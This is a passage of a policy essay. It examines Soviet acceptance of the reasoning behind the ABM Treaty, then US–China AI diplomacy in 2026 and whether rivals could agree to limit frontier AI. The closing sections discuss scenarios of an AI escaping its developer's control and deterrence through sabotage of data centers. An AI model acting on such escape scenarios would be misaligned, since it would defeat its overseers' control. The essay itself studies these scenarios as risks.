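McNamara thought the Americans had persuaded Soviet leaders of their theory. In a mid-1990s interview published by the National Security Archive, he said the treaty became possible only when Washington showed Moscow that nobody could limit offensive missiles without also limiting defenses. "So we finally proved that to the Soviets," he said.

McNamara was not well placed to know. He left the Pentagon in February 1968, more than a year and a half before SALT opened, and in the interview he put the start of the negotiations in late 1968. The Americans also did not have to prove that limits on offense and defense belonged together, since Kosygin had insisted on it at Glassboro. In 1970 and 1971, Moscow reversed its position and asked for a treaty on defense alone, while the Americans insisted on keeping the two linked. This reversal is good evidence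 that Soviet leaders had begun to worry about American defenses, but it is little evidence of how they saw their own.

The most direct Soviet statement comes from Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation at the strategic arms reduction (START) talks from 1989. Nazarkin wrote that Moscow at first rejected the American idea but that "in the long run, American reasons reached Soviet leaders." He did not name the leaders or the reasons, and he said only that the reasons led to the decision to negotiate about both offensive and defensive weapons. Timerbaev's recollection of Kirill Novikov places the argument in the Foreign Ministry, not in the Politburo.

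In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye gave a more general account. He examined five areas, including the spread of nuclear weapons and the stability of the arms race, and found that the amount of learning varied among them. He distinguished simple learning, in which a government finds better means to the same goal, from complex learning, in which it rethinks its goals and the trade-offs between them. Giving up a nationwide defense because the specialists could not make it work would be simple learning, while giving up one that might have worked because it would provoke the other side would be complex learning.

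The Soviet technical review of 1969–70 is evidence only of simple learning. But Nye argues that learning and agreements affect each other, so Soviet leaders could have signed the treaty in 1972 for their own reasons and come to believe the American theory later. The years after the treaty are therefore as relevant to this question as the years before it.

### Could Moscow have believed it would win?

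Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, thought Soviet leaders had never accepted anything like assured destruction. His best-known statement of this view was "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War", published in *Commentary* in July 1977. The year before, he had served on Team B, a panel of outside experts appointed by CIA director George H. W. Bush to reassess Soviet strategy.

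In an interview with WGBH, Pipes accused the CIA of "mirror imaging". He said its analysts assumed that Soviet planners shared the American view that a country gains nothing from having more weapons than it needs to deter an attack. He asked why, if the Soviet Union had reached parity in 1969, it went on to deploy missiles like the SS-18, which carried ten MIRVs.

A country that meant to survive a nuclear war would also want strong defenses, as Friel (2012) pointed out in summarizing Pipes's argument. The ABM Treaty is therefore hard for Pipes to explain, because Moscow gave up most of the defense that his reading of its doctrine required. One possible explanation is that Soviet agreement was partly feigned. A Hoover Institution commentary claims that after Glassboro the Soviet Union worked hard to convince Americans that it thought as they did, while its officers recorded their real views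 in a mostly classified literature.

Critics sometimes made Pipes's views sound more alarming than they were. In 1979 George Kistiakowsky, who had warned Johnson against missile defense twelve years earlier, said Pipes was suggesting that Moscow might be planning a war. Pipes denied this. He wrote that Soviet leaders did not want a war and hoped to reach their goals without one, but prepared for it.

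Raymond Garthoff, who had helped draft the ABM Treaty, answered Pipes's general argument in 1978. He said that armies everywhere train to win, and that Pipes had mistaken instructions on how to fight a nuclear war for a belief that somebody could win one. According to Garthoff, Soviet political and military leaders had accepted that either side could destroy the other even after being attacked, and saw arms limits as sensible in that situation.

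Later testimony favors Garthoff on this point. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes a command exercise held in 1972, the year of the treaty. Officers told the Soviet leaders that an American attack would kill 80 million citizens, about a third of the population, and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. The Soviet military's own estimate therefore exceeded the damage McNamara had set for assured destruction. A general who was present recalled that Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button and wanted the defense minister to assure him that it was only an exercise.

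This is stronger evidence than Brezhnev's public remarks that a nuclear war would be "unwinnable" and "madness", which Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* quotes, because it was not meant for a foreign audience. But it shows only that he knew his country was vulnerable, not that he thought it should be. A frightened leader might have wanted a better missile defense even more.

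The CIA's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* can reconcile much of what Pipes and Garthoff observed. It argues that Soviet strategists wanted to be able to survive and defeat the main enemy if deterrence failed, and believed that striving for this helped prevent war. Leaders who thought this way could dread nuclear war, admit that the Americans would retaliate, and still see nothing wrong with defending their people. Garthoff's reply refutes the idea that Moscow expected to win, but it has little bearing on Kosygin's attitude to missile defense.

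### An agreement based on a misunderstanding

Eric Grynaviski, a political scientist, doubts that the two governments needed to understand each other to cooperate. In *Eric Grynaviski's Constructive Illusions* (2014), a short account of his book, he argues that neither superpower knew what the other wanted from cooperation in the 1970s, and that they would not have cooperated if they had known.

His example is the announcement of 20 May 1971, in which the two governments promised to work out a missile defense treaty "together with" limits on offensive weapons. Kissinger told the American delegation that "together with" meant at the same time. Gerard Smith, its leader, took him to mean that the talks would alternate every few weeks between missile defense and offensive weapons. The Russian text used a weaker word, *pri*. Vladimir Semenov, Smith's Soviet counterpart, concluded that the negotiators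 would deal with missile defense first, but that the two agreements should appear together at the end.

Kissinger and Dobrynin had not planned the ambiguity, but it let each government endorse the announcement believing it had got the order it wanted. By then Nixon and Brezhnev had both publicly endorsed the process, and Grynaviski thinks it would have been enormously difficult for Nixon to walk away without a treaty.

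This account convincingly explains how a deadlock ended, but it explains less well why either side wanted a treaty, because the misunderstanding concerned the order in which issues would be negotiated. Soviet officials also understood American motives better than Grynaviski's general claim allows. In 1971 Andropov gave Ustinov a fairly accurate explanation of why the Pentagon feared an agreement on defense alone. The American proposal to allow the United States four sites and the Soviet Union one almost certainly showed Moscow that some people in Washington wanted an advantage, but the Soviets kept negotiating.

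Grynaviski's work is more useful as a warning against treating shared language as shared belief. In the preamble to the 1991 START I treaty, the two countries described strategic stability as an interest of both. But Cameron (2025) argues in *Negotiating Primacy* that the two governments had competing ideas of what stability meant and used them to promote competing agendas. When the Soviet diplomat Semenov called missile defense "destabilizing" in 1969, he may have been using the American term to argue for a Soviet position.

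### What Moscow built after 1972

Soviet weapons programs are a better guide to whether Soviet leaders accepted the American theory than the vocabulary they used. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), MIRVs were central to the Soviet buildup of the 1970s. Even the SALT II agreement of 1979 restricted them only moderately.

By McNamara's reasoning, MIRVs undermined the treaty's purpose because they threatened American missiles before the United States could launch them in retaliation. Just 106 SS-18s carried enough warheads to aim one at every American ICBM. A Soviet government that wanted the United States to be able to retaliate would have had reason not to build such a force.

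The same criticism applies to Washington, which deployed MIRVs first. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Garthoff called the lack of limits on MIRVs an important failure of the first SALT agreements. Soviet MIRVs are therefore evidence against Moscow having adopted the theory, but they do not show that it differed from Washington in this respect.

Missile defense research also continued, as the treaty allowed. Soviet engineers worked on powerful lasers to destroy warheads until 1978, when the program ended in failure. That same year the government approved work on two successors to the system then under development for Moscow, according to a Communist Party arms official's papers cited in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2013). One was to defend the Moscow industrial region, and the other was for "main administrative centers and military objects". Deploying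 the second system at several such places would have broken the treaty.

#### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The clearest Soviet violation was a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The treaty allowed new radars of this kind only on the edge of the country. The United States accused Moscow of a gross violation in 1983. Soviet officials denied it for years, saying the radar was for tracking objects in space. In September 1987 they let American visitors into the unfinished station, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Arms Control*, and in October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

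Moscow broke an important treaty rule with this radar but kept to the main one, the ban on a nationwide defense, since a single radar with no interceptors to guide was not such a defense. Still, the radar's location shows that the people who chose it either gave little weight to the treaty's reasoning about radars or assumed they could get away with ignoring it. The violation was also unusual, because most American complaints about Soviet compliance concerned gray areas of the text, as Podvig (2000) writes in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*. The two governments settled several of these complaints with agreed statements, such as one on what counted as testing equipment "in ABM mode".

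#### Star Wars

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the research program that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. The program would study lasers and other weapons, many of them in space, that might one day stop a large missile attack.

When Reagan proposed a missile defense in 1983, Soviet leaders immediately accused him of seeking the ability to strike first. They were relying on the argument that a defense works best for the side that attacks first. There is no record of anyone making that argument to Kosygin in 1967, but by 1983 it was standard in both capitals. Podvig notes that American intelligence analysts were applying it to the defenses around Moscow.

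In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the ABM Treaty allowed it to develop and test new kinds of defense, a reading that became known as the broad interpretation. Moscow objected strongly, and for the rest of the decade Soviet diplomats insisted on keeping the treaty "as signed in 1972". The broad interpretation eventually failed, but Podvig gives most of the credit to the US Senate, which did not want presidents to reinterpret treaties without its consent.

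Soviet officials' private decisions are more revealing. On 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two large programs of its own. D-20 covered ground-based defenses, including a system for protecting missile silos, and SK-1000 covered space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country decided to deploy a layered defense. The defense industry had seen SDI as a chance to win money for its projects, many of which were years old. Podvig concludes that worries about new defenses being destabilizing "played essentially no role" because the industry did not normally consider such things when it made decisions.

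The 1985 decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that Soviet leaders believed McNamara's theory. But it committed nobody to deployment, and even a firm believer in the treaty might have wanted some insurance against an American breakthrough. Podvig found that some political and military leaders had serious reservations about missile defense but had no alternative policy to offer.

The Soviet spacecraft Skif-DM was supposed to carry out experiments for a future orbital laser weapon. After Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan quarreled over tests in space at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Soviet officials removed the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit in May 1987, and by September work on its successor had stopped. Soviet leaders had come to see the project as an obstacle to an agreement with Washington. The American theory of arms races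 seems to have had little to do with their decision.

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in offensive weapons if both countries promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. Nazarkin did not know who had thought of the promise, but he suspected the military and the arms industry, which would have judged ten years long enough to develop ways of getting through an American missile defense. If he was right, they were planning the response that McNamara had described to Kosygin.

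Nazarkin's memories are the best evidence that some Soviet officials had come to accept the whole theory. In the talks on space weapons between 1989 and 1991, American negotiators encouraged the Soviets to develop a shield of their own. His delegation saw this as an invitation to a ruinous race that would not make the Soviet Union safer. McNamara had said much the same at lunch in Glassboro. Nazarkin may not have been typical, though. In December 1989 he went with eight leading Soviet scientists to two American laboratories working on SDI. He repeated at every stop, "in a robotic fashion", that the ABM Treaty was sacred, while the scientists showed an obvious professional interest in the equipment.

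### Russia changes its mind twice

The Soviet position softened just before the Soviet Union collapsed. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush proposed that both countries allow limited defenses against small or accidental attacks. Soviet leaders had always answered such proposals by saying that no defense would stay limited, but on 5 October Gorbachev said he was ready to discuss this one. According to Podvig, this was the first time Moscow had agreed to discuss a system that would violate the treaty.

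In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin told the United Nations Security Council that Russia was ready to build and operate a global missile defense jointly with the United States. In June he and President George H. W. Bush signed a statement that mentioned possible changes to existing treaties. That November Aleksandr Savel'yev, an arms control specialist who later co-wrote *The Big Five*, argued in the Heritage Foundation's *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* that the two countries should drop the ABM Treaty. He wrote that defenses would strengthen stability, contrary to what Soviet leaders used to say.

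A jointly run system would not necessarily threaten either country's ability to retaliate, so McNamara's theory did not strictly rule it out. But Podvig attributes Russia's enthusiasm to motives unrelated to strategic theory. Russia wanted to be treated as a partner, and its arms factories, which had lost state support, hoped for American contracts.

That mood had passed by 1995. The Clinton administration wanted to test defenses against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty allowed, and the two governments tried to agree on how to distinguish these from forbidden systems. In 1993 Washington proposed exempting any system not tested against targets faster than 5 kilometers a second. Moscow also wanted to limit interceptors to 3 kilometers a second, since a fast interceptor might be able to do more than its tests had shown. In January 1995, with the talks stuck, the Pentagon declared one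 of the disputed systems compliant, reversing its finding from two years earlier, and began testing it that April.

The Russian parliament grew suspicious and made the next arms reduction treaty conditional on the ABM Treaty surviving. In 1997 the two sides signed protocols that covered the slower interceptors but left the faster ones unresolved. By 2000 Russian officials were calling the ABM Treaty the "cornerstone of strategic stability" and saying that their position had never changed.

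Moscow's view of missile defense thus followed its relations with Washington quite closely. Russian leaders were relaxed about American defenses when they hoped for a partnership and alarmed when they did not. Governments do not usually change a settled belief about how weapons work because their diplomatic relations have changed.

### Washington did not hold to the theory either

American officials never agreed on the theory themselves, so it would be unfair to judge Moscow against an American consensus. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that Nixon's officials supported the treaty for incompatible reasons. Smith and the secretary of state, William Rogers, agreed with McNamara that missile defenses were dangerous. Melvin Laird and his deputy at the Pentagon, David Packard, thought missile defenses were an area of American superiority, because American electronics and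 computers would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviets could build.

The Senate changed Laird's and Packard's minds about a treaty. By the autumn of 1969 they doubted that Congress would pay for the full Safeguard system, and they decided to limit the Soviets to whatever level of missile defense Congress would allow the United States. When senators seemed willing in 1970 to fund more sites near missile silos, Laird and Packard regretted the offer of equal limits. They later proposed that the United States deploy thousands of short-range interceptors around its silos while the Soviet Union kept its one site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger thought the Soviets would never accept this.

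Maurer argues that the two camps could compromise because they had different time horizons. Officials who thought missile defense dangerous got immediate limits, which they expected to be permanent. Those who wanted an American advantage got continued research, a test program and a right to withdraw, and they could wait for better technology and a more supportive Congress. The treaty was useful to them as long as it restricted Soviet defenses more than American ones.

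By the late 1990s many of their successors thought the treaty's time had passed. The technology had improved, and North Korea and other states with small arsenals had given the United States a new reason to want missile defense. Clinton tried to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. On 13 December 2001, according to *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in a Russian Perspective* (2011), the George W. Bush administration announced that the United States would withdraw. The withdrawal took effect the following June.

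Vladimir Putin called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Moscow had reserved the right to leave START I if the ABM Treaty collapsed, but Nazarkin notes that it did not use that right. Nazarkin somewhat regretted the years both sides had spent arguing over it.

The mild reaction is consistent with McNamara's prediction, because the defenses the United States eventually built could have done little against an arsenal of Russia's size. It deployed only 44 long-range interceptors, in Alaska and California, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed at a single site, though they broke the treaty's central rule because they were meant to defend the whole country. A stronger response came in March 2018, when Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defenses, including a nuclear-powered cruise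 missile. He said that Russia had developed them because the United States had left the treaty. He had an interest in blaming Washington, but this was roughly the sequence McNamara had warned of.

The American argument over limiting missile defense has hardly changed since the 1960s. In *The Folly of Limiting U.S. Missile Defenses for Nuclear Arms Control*, Costlow (2021) quotes a letter urging Washington to include missile defense in its talks with Russia and China because Russia had made this a condition of taking part. He considers limits on missile defense a mistake.

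President Donald Trump went much further in the other direction. In January 2025 he ordered a defense of the whole country against missiles from major powers as well as small ones, with interceptors in space. That May he said the program, by then known as Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion and be working before the end of his term. The ABM Treaty would have forbidden both a nationwide defense and space-based interceptors. The same month, the Russian and Chinese governments issued a joint statement calling the plan destabilizing and accusing Washington of denying the connection between offensive and defensive weapons, which McNamara had argued for at Glassboro.

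### Did the limit need a shared theory?

Soviet leaders probably never accepted McNamara's theory as a whole, but the two countries could still agree on what to forbid. Soviet leaders came to believe, as McNamara did, that American defenses threatened their ability to retaliate. Some diplomats, and some of the scientists described earlier, came to see Soviet defenses as futile or provocative too, but the defense industry went on designing them. In the American government, the theory stopped being the common view when Nixon succeeded Johnson. The treaty nonetheless lasted thirty years, through the Soviet buildup of the 1970s, the Strategic Defense Initiative and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

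A shared theory might have helped preserve the treaty in 2001, when the United States no longer found the limits useful, but only if successive administrations had believed in it strongly enough to outweigh new threats and better technology. American politics had never produced such a belief. In Maurer's account, the treaty lasted because it served enough different purposes to keep supporters who disagreed with one another, and it ended when Americans who wanted an advantage no longer needed the treaty. The United States could leave legally because Pentagon and White House officials had insisted on a withdrawal clause, which the Soviet negotiators had thought unnecessary.

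## What do Washington and Beijing say about limiting AI?

The ABM Treaty restricted what each superpower could build. The American and Chinese governments have not come close to such an agreement on AI. Since May 2024 they have agreed to hold talks, to warn each other about serious incidents and, at least by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions.

Officials use words like "guardrails" and "human control" for different goals. They may mean keeping powerful AI models away from terrorists and criminals, or keeping humans in command of nuclear weapons. Two rivals could do both and still race to build better models. The closest equivalent of the ABM Treaty would be a limit on frontier AI itself, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Neither government has proposed one in its statements about the talks.

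| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | None announced |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to open a government dialogue |
| 20 September 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng, New York | First discussion under Trump |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Dialogue set up; agreement on a channel for reporting incidents |
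| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | By the American account, humans to be involved in military decisions |

### How the talks began

The Geneva meeting was mainly about military uses of AI. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were badly matched. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion moved from AI to politics and trade. Johnson may have had a similar difficulty at Glassboro, where Kosygin seems to have brought no military experts for McNamara to meet.

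Relations between Washington and Beijing over AI were tense as President Donald Trump prepared to visit Beijing in the spring of 2026. In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, according to Global News' *White House accuses China of theft of AI technology ahead of summit* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a better one, a cheap way to copy some of its abilities.

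Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. They agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Some websites have since wrongly called this agreement to talk a signed pact.

### Did the September talks take place?

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI in September 2026 as part of a trade negotiation. Five people familiar with the plans had told Reuters in July that the discussion would take place, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). On Sunday 20 September, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, for about eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage*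 (2026) quotes Bessent calling the day "a very successful engagement with the Chinese on trade and AI". The official Chinese report, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the trade talks at some length but includes only one short sentence on AI.

Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Afterward each government published a short passage on AI, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The governments said in nearly identical wording that they would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Both passages refer to the "next" exchange, so the governments apparently counted the New York discussion as the first.

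The American text uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue is therefore not specifically about machines that far exceed human ability. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

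The summit changed little else about AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) also found no major breakthroughs, though the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing research institute, said working-level contacts of this kind could make relations more durable than personal diplomacy between two leaders could.

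### What has followed since?

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". It includes no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

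Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Both governments had promised another exchange on AI by the end of the month, and Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session on AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention one.

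The two presidents expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known unfinished business for that meeting is trade, including tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce.

### Keeping models from criminals and terrorists

After the May summit, Bessent said the talks would cover best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, according to Semafor. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, reports that by early September American officials had suggested asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks that use AI.

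Both governments have an interest in this, since criminals can attack either country. But a serious effort to keep open models from criminals would restrict Chinese companies more than their American rivals. Anyone can download an open model, meaning one whose developer has published it, and people can often remove its safeguards. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, while most of their American rivals keep their best models on their own servers. Brookings lists the treatment of open models among the issues the two governments need to settle.

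The incident channel is a more modest measure, which Bessent described in September as a way to report an AI incident that "rises up to a national security level". As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Those details matter because a government may be reluctant to report an incident. Warning a rival that a model has escaped its developer's control means admitting a failure and may reveal what the model can do. Without a clear threshold for reporting, each side could decide that most incidents are too minor to report. Even a channel that worked perfectly would not limit AI, just as the hot line that Johnson and Kosygin used during the Six-Day War did not limit missiles.

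### Keeping humans in command of weapons

In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not provide any way to check compliance. They probably gave up little by agreeing, because neither government had announced any wish to hand that decision to a machine.

Bessent claimed a much broader agreement after Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which is a narrower rule. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision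 but may control very little of it.

Xinhua's account of the meeting omits this agreement. It quotes Xi as saying only that the two countries should make sure AI "always remains under human control", with no reference to weapons. Similarly, in May the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and that North Korea should give up its own. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) noted that Chinese statements affirmed neither point.

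Beijing has not confirmed the agreement on military decisions, so for now it rests on an American official's description of what the two leaders said to each other. Bessent may well have reported the conversation correctly, since Xi's general remark is compatible with his account and official summaries always leave things out.

### Limiting frontier AI itself

Trump has refused limits more explicitly than Xi. In September he said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main safeguard. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he also opposed global regulation, warning that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

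Xi sounds more favorable to limits. In Shenzhen he called on the two countries to strengthen "communication and coordination" against the safety risks of AI. Coordination could mean anything from an annual meeting to a treaty, and a promise to keep AI under human control would not limit how powerful a government makes it. Xi has not publicly offered to hold back Chinese models in return for American restraint. While the American president is refusing new rules, nobody is asking Xi to accept any, which also makes his position easier to take.

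Washington does try to limit frontier AI in China. American export controls keep the most advanced AI chips out of the country, and developers need large numbers of them to train and run the strongest models. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new measures also covered chips in data centers outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under license was the H200, which is in the company's second tier. He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind".

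### Suspicion in Beijing

American policy can look to Beijing like an attempt to limit Chinese AI but not American AI. Kosygin had a comparable worry in 1967 about a ban on missile defense that did not limit offensive missiles. American officials have done little to dispel the suspicion. Just before the May summit, Trump said he would remind Xi that the United States was leading in AI, according to The Standard's *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI*. Bessent called the United States "the undisputed leader in the world" when he announced the talks. In November he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

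Some Chinese commentators have a different explanation for why Washington wants to talk. Asia Times (2026) found state media and commentators arguing that the Trump administration feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. They also predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI, which it did less than two months after the September summit.

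The correct prediction does not prove that the talks were a trick. Chip controls have their own supporters in Washington, and an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai pointed out that domestic pressure for tighter controls had not eased around the May summit. The Commerce Department could have tightened the rules with or without talks on safety. Still, the events of November would have given a Chinese official who already distrusted the United States little reason to change his mind.

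The design of a limit would also affect who benefits from it. Suppose, for illustration, that American laboratories are nine months ahead. If both countries froze all development on the same day, China would stay nine months behind. If they instead agreed to cap capability just above today's best American models, American laboratories would reach the cap first and have to stop, and Chinese laboratories would catch up. Beijing therefore has good reason to distrust a freeze, and Washington has good reason to distrust a cap. A freeze on missiles in 1967 would have raised the same problem, since the United States was well ahead.

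### The American debate

Americans disagree about whether to seek an agreement with China, and Semafor found that they do not split neatly along party lines. Even those who want a channel for talks are wary of trusting Beijing, while some skeptics think talks could backfire.

The case for talking relies mostly on dangers that neither country can handle alone. A cyberattack by criminals using AI, or by a model acting outside its developer's control, could look like a deliberate attack by the other government. A prompt warning would help even if the two governments distrusted each other, and arguably more if they did. Both would also benefit from knowing how to test a model before release, because a badly tested model from either country could harm people in the other. Brookings supports cooperation on urgent risks but wants the two governments to settle who attends the talks, how the talks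 relate to American chip controls, and what to do about Chinese access to American models.

The conservative Heritage Foundation was more cautious in *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026), published before Xi's visit. It warned against giving up lasting American strategic advantages for temporary diplomatic gains, and wanted to judge the summit partly by whether China had made measurable progress on its earlier promises. Kratsios's accusation gives this argument some force. If Chinese companies are secretly copying American models on an industrial scale, and Beijing tolerates it, Americans have reason to doubt that Beijing would enforce a limit on those companies. An agreement that only one side kept would leave that side worse off than no agreement.

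The Heritage Foundation does not oppose all contact, however. After the May summit, its *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) predicted that future meetings would be about managing tensions, testing commitments and limiting risks. An incident channel fits that description well. The United States would give up almost nothing, and Americans could learn from small promises whether China keeps its word. Exchanging test methods is a harder case, because a detailed account of how a government tests its models can reveal what that government thinks the models can do.

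The objection about lost advantages is strongest against a limit on frontier AI, and the usual arguments for dialogue don't answer it. The risk of a misunderstanding justifies a hot line, but it doesn't show that either country should build less capable models. To justify a limit, supporters have to argue that the models are dangerous whoever builds them. If the main danger is that China will overtake the United States, Trump is right to refuse limits that would narrow the American lead. But a lead offers no protection if the main danger is that developers will lose control of a very capable model, because the leading country would probably face that danger first.

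## Could rival AI governments be persuaded as quickly?

Two beliefs could lead a government to accept limits on frontier AI. It might believe that a decisive lead would provoke its rival into a dangerous response, an argument similar to the one McNamara made to Kosygin about missile defense. Or it might believe that a very capable AI system could escape its developer's control, a danger that exists whatever the rival does. A government could hold either belief without the other, and different evidence would persuade it of each.

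### Would a lead provoke the rival?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI company founder Alexandr Wang set out the argument about provocation. They imagine a country close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the country succeeds and keeps control, it could dominate its rivals, perhaps by locating their missile submarines or building an effective missile defense. If it loses control, its rivals are in danger too. Either way, the rivals have reason to stop the project. They could begin by spying and secretly sabotaging the model's training, move on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data centers. A government that understood this would expect to lose its project before finishing it. They call this standoff mutual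 assured AI malfunction.

McNamara had also argued that an advantage is worth little once the other side responds, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite the ABM Treaty as a precedent. In their scheme, a data center hardened against attack is the equivalent of a missile defense, because a country that could protect its computers could race ahead without fear of sabotage. They want governments to agree not to harden their data centers. An American president would then have to leave the country's most valuable computers open to Chinese attack, which would be about as hard to justify to the public as leaving cities open to missiles.

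They think this deterrence could work without lengthy treaty negotiations, as long as governments recognize their situation. The Soviet case gives some reason to doubt that recognition is enough. Kosygin could restate McNamara's argument correctly in February 1967, but Soviet negotiators showed no interest in giving up a nationwide defense until about three years later, and by then they had other reasons for giving it up.

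Critics also doubt that the threat of sabotage would be so effective. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as worth considering if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seemed imminent, but finds it implausible that it would stop AI progress for good. Deterrence could also lead to war, particularly if developers learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, leaving missiles as the only threat.

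In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of five papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller points out that the American AI industry is large and varied, which already makes it hard to attack effectively. He also notes that a country losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy its opponent's more valuable ones. A threat to damage its projects in return would not deter such a country. This makes an attack on the leader more plausible and the standoff less stable.

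James Fearon, in the same collection, gives reasons for rivals to be less alarmed. He thinks AI will neither allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor produce a perfect missile defense. Nobody can test such complicated operations under real conditions, and the other side can respond with decoys and other countermeasures, as the designers of the A-35 discovered. If Fearon is right, a country that falls behind in AI still has its nuclear deterrent and has less reason to risk a war. But Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a government might attack to stop a rival from gaining a capability that AI could never provide.

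The claim about provocation therefore depends on predicting how another government will behave, as McNamara's did. Washington would probably believe the claim only after seeing Beijing prepare such attacks, and those preparations would also help the Americans who want to race faster.

### Would the developer lose control?

People could lose control of AI gradually, by depending on it for more and more decisions, or suddenly, if somebody deliberately released a dangerous system. Hendrycks and colleagues pay most attention to automated AI research. In their example, a developer builds an AI that can do world-class research at 100 times human speed and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year, and people might not be able to follow it. They judge that loss of control would be the likely result if anyone did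 this at full speed with existing safeguards, but they admit that nobody could repeatedly test the later stages without risking disaster.

A government's own experts can test its own models for this danger, so it can take the danger seriously without a theory about its rival. Soviet leaders learned in much the same way, from a review by Soviet specialists, that a nationwide missile defense was not feasible. That review probably did more to change their policy than McNamara's argument did. Evidence of this kind could persuade Washington and Beijing separately, even if neither trusts the other.

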